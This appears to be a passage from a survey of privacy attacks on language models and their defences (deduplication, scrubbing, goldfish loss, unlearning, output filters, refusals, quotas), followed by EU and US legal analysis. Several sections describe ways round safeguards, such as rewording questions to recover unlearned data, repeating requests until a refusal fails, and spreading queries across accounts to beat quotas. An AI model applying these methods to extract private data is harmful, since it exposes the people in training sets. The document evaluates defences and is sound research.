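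The proof compares two upper bounds, one on extracting training text and one on telling whether a text was in the training data. At epsilon 2, the bound on extraction is higher whenever someone could guess the text more than about 30% of the time without the model. Comparing upper bounds doesn't show that any actual private model leaks, so the proof alone is weaker than it sounds.

Che and colleagues' reply seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic and settles most of the dispute.

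They show that differential privacy limits extraction up to a threshold that depends on how easily someone could guess the secret beforehand, and that Liu and colleagues' counterexamples all lie beyond it. When delta is zero, keeping the chance that a single guess is correct below 1% requires a secret with at least 739 equally likely values at epsilon 2, or about 298,000 at epsilon 8. Phone numbers and account numbers usually meet this requirement at epsilon 2, but a yes-or-no diagnosis or a widely quoted passage does not.

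The experiments fit this reading. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy, fewer passages were extractable, but lowering epsilon further made little difference, especially for ten-token passages. They counted any extractable passage, including predictable boilerplate, and assumed an attacker with ideal settings, whereas Noor and colleagues counted only contact details that the model actually output.

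### Tampered training

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, studied an attacker who interferes with training to make the model memorize someone else's secret more strongly. They report that, at every noise level they tested, training with differential privacy stopped the model from printing the secret. They then ranked possible secrets by how the model scored them and their near neighbours, and concluded that this method gets around differential privacy.

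Their own results, from a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, don't support that conclusion for any meaningful epsilon:

| Epsilon | Best position the secret reached |
|---|---|
| 10 | Top 100 |
| 100 | Top 100 |
| 500 | Top 50 |
| Infinite (almost no noise) | First |

At epsilon 10, the secret scored slightly below the decoys' average, so its place in the top 100 means little. The successful runs used an infinite epsilon, which provides no privacy guarantee, so they didn't break one. Tampering with the data can't break the guarantee, because it holds whatever the other records contain, as long as training follows the procedure. An attacker who can change the training program itself could violate that condition.

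Al Mamun and colleagues make a stronger case that differential privacy makes a model less useful. At epsilon 10, their model predicted text so badly that it would have been of little use. A developer might then be tempted to reduce the noise until the privacy guarantee disappears, while still calling the training private.

### Checking a claim of differential privacy

An audit can disprove a claimed epsilon but can't confirm one. Suppose a developer claims epsilon 2 and an auditor's membership test reaches a 20% hit rate at 1% false alarms. The formula allows a hit rate of at most 7.4% at epsilon 2, and a rate of 20% requires an epsilon of at least about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). If the test was large enough to rule out luck, the claim is wrong. A 5% hit rate would be consistent with the claim, but a better attack might exceed the limit.

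The test can also be flawed. Marek and colleagues attacked models fine-tuned at epsilon 0.1, where no attack should have an AUC above about 0.525, but they measured AUCs as high as 0.80. Either the training protected the data less than intended, or the test picked up differences between members and non-members that had nothing to do with training. The same caution applies to their results at epsilon 8, where the strongest attack had an average AUC between 0.73 and 0.78.

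In the models Noor and colleagues trained without noise, one strong membership score was barely better than chance at predicting which planted details a model would reveal. Che and colleagues built a model that passed the usual audits but reproduced a hidden text from a single prompt. This required a dishonest developer, but regulators have to allow for that possibility. Auditors should therefore test extraction directly and inspect the training code and the privacy accounting.

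In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), by Near, Darais and colleagues. NIST says a lack of standards had made it hard for organisations to judge software vendors' privacy claims. The guidelines arrange the factors to check as a pyramid, with epsilon at the top and the exposure of data during collection at the base, so a small epsilon gives little protection if the lower layers are weak.

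In slides on the guidelines, NIST warns that noise has a bigger effect on small groups and can create or amplify bias. If a clinic trained its model with differential privacy, the model would work worst for patients with rare conditions, who would be the easiest to identify without that protection. NIST also notes that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data. An agent that breaks into the clinic's server can read the patient files even if the clinic trained its model with differential privacy.

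## Filtering outputs, limiting access and removing data

Many developers will decide that differential privacy reduces accuracy too much. Defences that reduce accuracy less offer no guarantee, and most of them protect against one kind of attack much better than the others. A developer can apply them before, during or after training, or each time the model answers a user.

### Removing duplicates

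Models mostly memorize text that they see repeatedly, so removing duplicates from the training data makes extraction harder. According to *Merlin* (2026), researchers found exact duplication rates of 6.7% in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 18.6% in the news collection RealNews. In work covered by the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without exact and near copies.

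Copies of each personal detail need to be counted separately, because a tool that compares whole documents would keep 20 different support tickets containing the same customer's phone number. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers, changing only how often each one appeared. Given the text that came before a detail, the model revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. They repeated the surrounding text too, so a phone number scattered across different tickets might leak less. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing at ten repetitions but 61.7% at fifty, so a developer can't assume that a number of copies that was safe for one model is safe for another.

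One remedy is to delete every record that repeats an email address, but that throws away useful text. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) proposes masking to reduce the repetition while keeping the dataset's size and variety. Near copies also add to memorization. *Merlin* cites research in which they added about 0.8 times as much as exact copies, so ten lightly edited versions of a letter would add roughly as much as eight identical ones.

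Developers can also find the passages a model is likely to memorize before they train on them. Borkar and colleagues used counts of exact and near copies, along with other measurements of the text and of the model before fine-tuning, to predict which passages the model would memorize. Their predictions had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.999. The counts alone predicted memorization well in datasets with many duplicates.

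Persistence does little to help an agent get past a limit on queries, because a passage the model has barely learned can take millions of queries to extract. The limit is less effective against someone who already knows the opening of a distinctive record.

### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing means finding personal details in the training text and replacing them with placeholders. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested scrubbing on medical and legal conversations with invented clients. Without scrubbing, an attacker who knew only a patient's name got the right email address among five guesses 4.64% of the time, compared with 2.54% for the same model before fine-tuning. An attacker who had the patient's record with the personal details removed succeeded 7.43% of the time, compared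 with 0.74% before fine-tuning. A developer who shares a scrubbed dataset but trains on the original therefore helps attackers recover the removed details.

Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed the data with Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft. It handled email addresses well but missed nearly half of the mentions of places. It also misidentified other numbers, such as quantities of medication, as dates of birth. A clinic that used it to prepare training data could therefore fail to remove where a patient lives and delete the dose of a drug they take.

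General measures of quality hardly changed, but the model trained on scrubbed text did worse on tasks that required personal details someone had legitimately given it, such as editing a letter. It left placeholders in its answers to about 36% of such medical requests and 15% of the legal ones, while the model trained on the original text never did.

If a scrubbing tool removes a phone number everywhere in the training data, an attacker can't extract it from the model, even with the weights. Scrubbing does much less against membership inference, since most of each record remains in the training data. Lermen and colleagues' test on Anthropic's redacted interviews suggests that the remaining text can also identify someone.

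### Training that discourages word-for-word recall

Goldfish loss is a training method that skips some tokens when it adjusts the model. The model still processes the whole passage but isn't trained to predict the skipped tokens, so it has to guess them when reproducing the passage. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, going through the set 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when one token in four was skipped.

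Later work tested the method on larger models under more normal conditions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) scores the overlap between a model's output and the original text from 0 to 1. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages. Models trained with goldfish loss that skipped only 2% of tokens stayed below 0.4 and did as well as ordinary models on other tasks. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with up to 70 billion weights that were trained with the method. Their overlap with passages planted in the training data was about 0.18, the same as for unrelated books.

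These results are for long passages, and the method protects short secrets much less well. Suppose a phone number takes up four tokens. If training skips one token in four at random, the chance that it skips none of the four is 0.75⁴, or 32%. If it skips 2% of tokens, the chance is 92%. So a setting that protects a novel can leave most phone numbers as exposed as before, which makes the method a poor defence for customer records. Even when training does skip one or two of a number's tokens, a persistent agent can keep guessing at them, which it could not do with the hundreds missing from a book.

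### Unlearning

A developer sometimes needs to remove a record after training, for example because a patient asks for deletion. Retraining without the record does this properly but is expensive. Unlearning instead adjusts the finished model, with the aim of getting the same result.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well unlearning works. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove what it had learned about two of them. The paper drew wider attention after Microsoft Research published *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* on 30 November 2026.

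On the standard test, which checks how closely a model resembles one that never saw the deleted facts, three of the methods scored above 0.9 out of 1. The team then had a second language model reword the 40 questions about the deleted authors in eight styles and revise the attempts that failed. A third model judged whether each answer gave away the deleted information:

| Unlearning method | Score on the standard test | Reworded questions that recovered information |
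|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The widely reported 84.3% belongs to the method that also did worst on the standard test. All the percentages are probably too high as measures of what the models remembered, because the judge accepted some wrong answers. For example, one model gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist. The judge counted this as a leak, although the right answer was florist and game developer. A person who checked ten answers found deleted information in six. The judge had flagged seven, and its verdict matched the person's on seven of the ten.

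The bigger gap is that the study gives no figure for a model that had never been trained on data about these authors. In the paper's main example, a model correctly says that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Other answers are much harder to guess. One model repeated, almost word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. So the unlearned models clearly kept some of the information, but the study can't show how much.

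An Anthropic study from the same month as Microsoft's announcement supports the same conclusion, though it concerned knowledge about hacking, not personal data. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

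Unlearning can also fail without an attacker doing anything. A developer may test a model at full precision and then release a compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware. The forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports that compression to 4 bits per weight brought back a substantial share of the supposedly removed knowledge. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model can also often reconstruct a deleted fact from related facts that remain in it. For example, if a clinic removes a patient's diagnosis from a model but leaves the prescription, the model may still reveal the diagnosis.

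Persistent agents are a problem here because they can easily reword a question many times. A developer who expects deletion requests could keep the records in a searchable database, where they are easy to delete, instead of training on them. The database then needs its own access controls.

### Output filters

An output filter can compare each answer with a store of protected text and block any match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training data. The filter still let near copies through, in some cases without any change to the prompts.

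A filter with looser matching would catch a letter with a few words changed, but it would also block ordinary text that resembles something in the store, such as a standard appointment reminder.

A filter that looks for long matches will miss short details such as phone numbers. To catch them, the clinic has to either store all its patients' numbers next to the chatbot, which gives attackers a new target, or block everything that looks like a phone number, including its own.

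Newer results support much the same conclusion. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues extracted long, near-exact passages of books from commercial chatbots despite the companies' safeguards. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which studies ways of suppressing personal details inside a model, treats Ippolito and colleagues' result as a warning that good scores on a surface measure don't guarantee privacy. Filters still help against accidental leaks, but they do nothing once someone has downloaded the model.

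### Refusals

Developers can also train a model to decline requests for training text or private details. This makes the model less likely to produce memorized text, but the text remains in the weights. The reduction can be large, as Liu and colleagues found with the book passages described earlier.

An attacker's persistence matters more against refusals than against any other defence. If a model wrongly complies with 1 request in 1,000, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is above 99%. Ahmed and colleagues needed about 20 times as many attempts on GPT-4.1 as on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That difference would discourage a person working by hand, but a program would only cost more to run.

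Refusals don't address membership inference. The attacker already has the record and only measures how the model responds to it, so there may be no request for private data to refuse.

### Withholding probabilities and limiting queries

Many attacks use output probabilities to rank guesses, so a service can make these attacks harder by returning only text. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5 and Claude as returning no probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step.

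Returning only 20 probabilities gives little protection. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on their medical conversations and attacked it through Google's normal interface, knowing only the patients' names. The right email address was among their top 50 guesses 13.18% of the time, up from 5.45% before fine-tuning, though an attacker would still have to work out which guess was right. Withholding probabilities altogether protects more, but not completely, since it reduced InferPilot's accuracy on only three of five services.

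The effect of a query quota depends on how many queries the attack needs, which is about 2^b in Liu and colleagues' measure. If a service allows 1,000 queries per account per day:

| b | Time with one account | Time with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 day | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 2.9 years | 10 days |
| 30 | 2,940 years | 29 years |

A quota does not protect text that comes out easily, and text at b = 30 is already expensive to extract without one. It helps most with text between these extremes, provided the service can stop one person from opening 100 accounts. An agent can spread an attack over ten days, so the quota should limit each verified customer over months as well as each account per day.

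Quotas should also slow down model inversion by attackers who don't have the weights, because reconstructing each face can take a very large number of queries. Quotas barely affect membership inference. An attacker who wants to know whether one patient's record was in the training data may need only a few queries to the target model, because most of the computation goes into training reference models on the attacker's own computers.

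Account monitoring could catch what quotas miss, such as one customer sending thousands of near-identical requests. But it is unclear how well it works against privacy attacks. Wu and colleagues ran their agents without monitoring, so their results don't show whether a provider would have noticed the attacks.

### A defence against membership inference

Fu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a defence that needs no retraining. The service gets two answers to each question, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original model, which was not trained on the private data. A third model compares them and writes the final answer, with instructions to avoid copying distinctive wording and to be cautious about answers in which the fine-tuned model has unusually high confidence. This should make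 it harder to tell from the final answer whether a record was in the fine-tuning data.

The team tested it on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on trivia questions, using seven published attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the most successful attack caught 21.2% of members without the defence and 1.0% with it, which is no better than guessing. Another attack fell from 13.5% to 2.1%. The AUCs of both attacks fell less, from about 0.76 to about 0.6, so overall they still did better than guessing.

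The largest AUC improvement the paper claims is the least convincing. Against LiRA, the AUC fell from 0.452 to 0.230, which the paper counts as a 49% reduction. But an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the attack was already failing without the defence. At 0.230, the attack ranked non-members above members 77% of the time, so its scores separated the two groups better than before, but in reverse order. A defence should bring the AUC closer to 0.5, and ranking the lowest AUC as best hides this.

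The defence also needs three models to run for each answer, and the seven attacks weren't designed to counter it. Fu and colleagues found that models leaked less when they looked up the trivia in a database than when they were fine-tuned on it, with an average AUC nearly 10% lower. This finding may be more useful to a developer than the defence.

### Testing a defence properly

Aerni and colleagues' 2024 paper on misleading evaluations, discussed under membership inference, examined five defences of this kind. The original tests had understated leakage about tenfold. The original researchers had averaged over all records, used weak attacks, and not compared their defences with well-tuned private training. Under stricter tests, none of the five did as well as private training that added too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee. A developer who can't use a strict epsilon should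 therefore still consider a loose one before turning to an untested alternative.

As with the Enron addresses, an average can hide the people who most need protection. Suppose a chatbot's training data covers 20,000 customers, and a defence protects all of them except 20 whose details appear in dozens of tickets. A tester who checks 100 customers at random has a 90% chance of picking none of the 20 and reporting no leaks. Testing the 100 customers whose details appear most often would probably reveal the problem. Borkar and colleagues' predictions could provide such a list. Membership scores are a worse guide, as Noor and colleagues found using planted details.

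Testing a defence also requires an attack adapted to it, as Smith and colleagues showed with their attacks on model-inversion defences. A developer who reports only the result of a standard attack may sincerely believe the defence works, even if an adapted attack would defeat it.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) proposes testing unlearning at three levels: the original questions, the same questions in other words, languages or scripts, and deliberate attempts to recover the information. The paper's experiment shows why the second level matters. After facts were removed from Llama 3 in English, the model passed the standard test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. Removing the facts in Hindi worked in Hindi but not consistently elsewhere.

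Gupta and colleagues found much less leakage across languages. Only 2.95% of answers to translated questions overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leakage. But they measured shared wording, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored exactly zero. If the model answered in those scripts and the reference answers were in English, even a correct answer would have scored zero.

An attack can also be too strong to test whether unlearning worked. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that attacks which tune a model's input numerically can make it output text it never learned. An auditor who used one would conclude that every unlearning method had failed. The remedy is to run the same attack on a model that was not trained on the text, or on text that was not in the training data, as Cooper and colleagues do for extraction.

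Finally, the tester should attack the version that users will get, including any compression, filters and limits. The table summarises the expected effect of each defence, with differential privacy for comparison. Where no test measured an effect, the entry is a judgement based on how the defence works.

| Defence | Data extraction | Membership inference | Model inversion | What persistence gains an attacker |
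|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Strong for repeated text, weaker for distinctive records | Some help, since repeated records are easier to detect | Little | Little |
| Scrubbing | Strong for details the tool finds, none for those it misses | Little | None for faces | Nothing for removed details |
| Goldfish loss | Strong for long passages, weak for phone numbers | Little | Not designed for it | Little for long passages, more for short details |
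| Unlearning | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable, as *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* found traces of deleted classes in image models | A lot |
| Output filter | Good for exact copies, poor for near copies | Little | None | Some, if near copies are enough |
| Refusals | Useful against casual attempts | None | None | A lot |
| Withholding probabilities | Some | Some | Some, though attacks using only names have worked | Some, by sending more queries |
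| Quotas and monitoring | Useful when extraction needs many queries | Little | Useful if the attacker lacks the weights | Depends on how easily the attacker can open more accounts |
| Ensemble of models | Not designed for it | Promising, but untested against adapted attacks | Not designed for it | Unknown |
| Differential privacy | Strong for secrets that are hard to guess | Guaranteed limit | Limits what each photograph adds, less so for a person with many | Only more guesses, within the guarantee |

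## What data-protection, AI and copyright rules ask for

Hardly any laws mention data extraction or membership inference by name. Most rules depend on a broader question, such as whether someone could realistically get personal data out of a model, and regulators and courts need research like the work described above to answer it.

### Is a trained model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, but not anonymous information. If a clinic trains a model on patient letters, the letters are personal data, but it is less clear whether the finished model is. If it is, the clinic needs a legal basis for keeping, using and sharing the model, and patients can ask the clinic to remove their details from it. If the model is anonymous, those duties apply only to the letters.

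Hamburg's data-protection authority, HmbBfDI, took the view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data. After training, according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), a model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". On this view, merely storing a model isn't processing under the GDPR, and people can request information, correction or deletion only for the system's inputs and outputs.

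In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could either extract personal data about anyone in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

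The experiments favour the EDPB's position. Hamburg argues from the form in which a model holds information, but the test under the GDPR is whether someone can get at it, and GPT-J-6B produced hundreds of real Enron addresses in each run. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

Hamburg's view does fit most of the people in a large training set. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position, that a model contains only the few personal details it memorized because they occurred often, and that getting them out takes the right prompt. Whether anyone is likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. The Enron counts support the claim about frequency, since addresses that occurred once almost never came out. But a model that protects everyone except the receptionist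 whose signature is on thousands of messages still isn't anonymous under the EDPB's test.

If a model retains personal data, the EDPB also expects any other company deploying it to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then truly anonymised it, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. This gives developers whose training may have been unlawful a strong reason to claim anonymity, so regulators should examine such claims closely.

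### How cheap agents change the test

The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means of identifying someone is not "reasonably likely to be used" if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality, because identifying the person would be impossible or illegal, or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB explains how to apply this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

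Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on patient letters, puts it on its website and wants to call the model anonymous. The draft guidelines would lead it through these steps:

1. List who might try. The EDPB's examples include rogue employees, partners, friends, neighbours, journalists, unethical companies and cybercriminals. The clinic can't leave out an ex-partner because they seem to have no motive, since the EDPB warns against relying on "lack of motivation", which is hard to prove and can change.
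2. Ask what those people could do with help. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company can't carry out a re-identification technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts. It's a short step from there to an ex-partner who can't write an attack but can pay an AI agent to run one.
3. Estimate the effort. The EDPB already considers that time and cost would not generally rule out existing techniques, and expects agentic AI to reduce both further. InferPilot's low cost supports that for small image models. The clinic could still argue disproportionate effort if a passage takes a billion queries to extract.
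4. Identify what else the attacker needs. The EDPB thinks time and cost matter most when the missing information is scattered or hard to reach, though AI may speed up the search if the sources are public. An agent can find a patient's employer online, but not their blood results.
5. Consider whether the law would stop them. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but drops the assumption if there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. A ban in the chatbot's terms of use is only a contract, so it can support technical protection but not replace it.
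6. Repeat the exercise. If better technology makes identification more than insignificantly likely, data that was anonymous becomes personal again, and whoever is processing it is accountable.

Agents matter most in steps 2 and 3, where they weaken the argument that attackers lack the necessary skill, and much less in step 4. A clinic has a better argument if it relies on the secrecy of its patients' records than on the difficulty of the attack, provided that people who already hold some of the records can't access the model.

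Step 6 is a particular problem for open-weight models. A developer who finds that a new attack works can withdraw a chatbot, but can't recall copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. A developer should therefore allow a much wider safety margin before publishing weights. The EDPB recommends safety margins for analyses that depend on what particular people can do.

The EDPB requires an attack to be accurate and confident enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently, but not certain. In one example, an attacker infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff, gets one right and can't tell which. That isn't enough to make the data personal. By the same reasoning, the real Enron addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues recovered would be weak evidence against a model if the attacker couldn't tell them from the invented ones.

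The result can also depend on the attacker. As in the HIV clinic example, an attack that is nearly always wrong about strangers can be mostly right about someone the attacker already suspects. The same model could therefore pass if only strangers had access and fail if an ex-partner did. The EDPB sets no percentage threshold for sufficient confidence, so regulators and courts will have to decide such cases.

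### The SRB ruling

The Court of Justice made this dependence on who holds the data explicit in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

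Under the EDPB's reading, a model isn't always anonymous for a customer who couldn't attack it. If the customer is likely to pass the data on to someone who can identify the people in it, the data counts as personal for the customer too. If a cloud company runs the clinic's model on the clinic's behalf, the clinic's ability to identify patients determines whether the data is personal for both of them. The court also held that the agency's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could.

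The ruling helps most with models that few people can reach. The EDPB's 2024 opinion already allowed different levels of testing for models used only by employees and models open to an unknown number of people. An internal model still needs testing, because employees may know the people in the data.

### Evidence for a claim of anonymity

The EDPB's opinion lists what regulators should look at, and the table compares this list with the research findings above. The middle and right-hand columns are judgements based on those findings, not requirements.

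| What the EDPB looks for | Evidence that would carry weight | Evidence that would carry little |
|---|---|---|
| Careful selection and preparation of data | A count of how often each personal detail still occurs after removing duplicates | A statement that a scrubbing tool processed the data |
| Training methods that limit identification | Differential privacy for each person, with epsilon and delta or μ | The words "trained with differential privacy" and no numbers |
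| Tests against known attacks | Extraction tests on the most repeated records, and membership tests on randomly chosen members and non-members | An average accuracy on a test set that a blind classifier could also solve |
| Resistance to someone with direct access to the model | Attacks that use the weights | Tests through the website with the output filter switched on |
| Documentation | Who tested the model, when, how and how far, with the results | An undated certificate |

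The EDPB points out that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. If a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that the anonymisation worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The 2026 draft also says that an inference about someone counts against anonymity only if it relies on the data in question and couldn't come from general knowledge or the population at large. If nobody can trace how a model arrives at an inference, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without that person's records and checking whether the inference still works. Shokri and colleagues proposed much the same standard in 2016. Under this standard, only the small extra accuracy on patients in the warfarin model's training data would count against anonymity.

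Organisations can afford to retrain a small classifier without one person's data and compare the results. Few could afford to do this for a large language model, so control text and differential privacy are more useful there. Differential privacy directly addresses the EDPB's comparison because it limits how much one person's data can affect the model, but a large epsilon makes that limit weak.

France's regulator, the CNIL, gives more practical instructions. Its July 2025 guidance asks developers who trained a model on personal data to assess whether the model is anonymous and, in many cases, to attack it and document the results. The guidance treats products separately from the models they contain, so a company whose product uses a model that isn't anonymous can try to show that the product's users couldn't extract the data. Access limits and filters can support that case, but they don't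 make the model anonymous.

The CNIL is also working with France's cybersecurity agency and research partners on PANAME, a project to build a software library for privacy tests on AI models. Shared software would make developers' results easier to compare, but a developer could still choose a flawed test set, so regulators would have to inspect the test data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. One proposal would have added to the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily have been personal merely because someone could use it to identify a person (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A company holding a model could then have argued that it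 could not extract anything itself, and what an outsider with a capable agent could extract would have mattered less.

By May 2026, national governments had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms from their draft, including this one, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition, sets standards for replacing names with codes, and adds provisions on sensitive data and on the legal ground for using personal data in AI training. The privacy campaign group noyb calls the AI provisions "digital expropriation" and says they create massive loopholes.

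Easier rules on training would not make a model anonymous. A developer might find it simpler to justify using personal data, but would still need to either show that the data couldn't be extracted or accept that the GDPR applies to the model.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before final negotiations can start. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's talks had paused because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. Anyone assessing a model now should use the existing definition.

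### The EU AI Act

The AI Act deals with attacks more directly than the GDPR does, but for fewer systems. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against attacks on confidentiality and other attacks, such as tampering with the training data. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices. Article 15 would probably cover the lender's model from the earlier example but not the shop's support chatbot.

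Article 15 sets no maximum hit rate and doesn't specify which attacks a company must try. Developers will depend on technical standards for those details, and a standard that measured attacks by their average accuracy would have the flaw that Carlini and colleagues identified.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The part of the Digital Omnibus that covers the AI Act moved faster than the GDPR part, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on it on 7 May 2026. The deal postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The GDPR's security duties already apply to a clinic or lender that processes personal data, so patients' records still have legal protection during the delay.

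Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

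These duties could prompt a provider to test for extraction, but the Act doesn't list it as a required test for every model. The summary of training content is too general for a person to learn from it whether their own records were included.

### Copyright in the weights

Courts have faced a similar dispute about whether a model contains a copy of its training text. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the German music-rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and held that memorization in the weights is itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ruled that the exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because the exception covers copying works to analyse them, not keeping them in the finished model.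 The court also held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI appealed.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way on a related question. The photo agency Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the UK. The judge rejected this because the model's weights did not store the photographs and never had. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

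The two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the evidence differed. The Munich court had near-exact lyrics and reasoned that they were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by coincidence. This reasoning is an informal version of the control test, which is more reliable for longer text. The London court started from the position that the weights held no copies. A claimant with results like those for *Harry Potter* could make a much stronger case than Getty did.

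Later in December 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court found that LAION, a non-profit, had lawfully downloaded a photographer's picture while building a dataset for AI training. The case concerned copying before training, so the court did not decide whether a finished model can contain a copy.

Copyright rulings have little bearing on private details. Copyright doesn't protect a phone number, because it is a fact rather than a creative work. A rights holder also needs to show only that a model holds a copy, not that an attacker could realistically extract it. But a firm that has tested whether its model reproduces lyrics can use much of the same tooling to test for patient letters.

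### United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California comes closest, and since January 2025 its consumer privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This settled, for California, a question that had divided European regulators. In August 2024, while the state legislature was considering the change, Bloomberg Law saw Hamburg's position as the start of a possible split between the US and the EU. The two sides have been closer since the EDPB's opinion that December.

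California's test is whether an AI system can output personal information, with no exception like the EDPB's for cases where the likelihood is insignificant. Read literally, the law could apply to a system that leaks a single address. But it excludes most publicly available information, so it would rarely cover contact details taken from public web pages, whereas the GDPR covers both public and private details. A Californian whose support tickets a company used for fine-tuning has a better claim than one whose address was on a web page.

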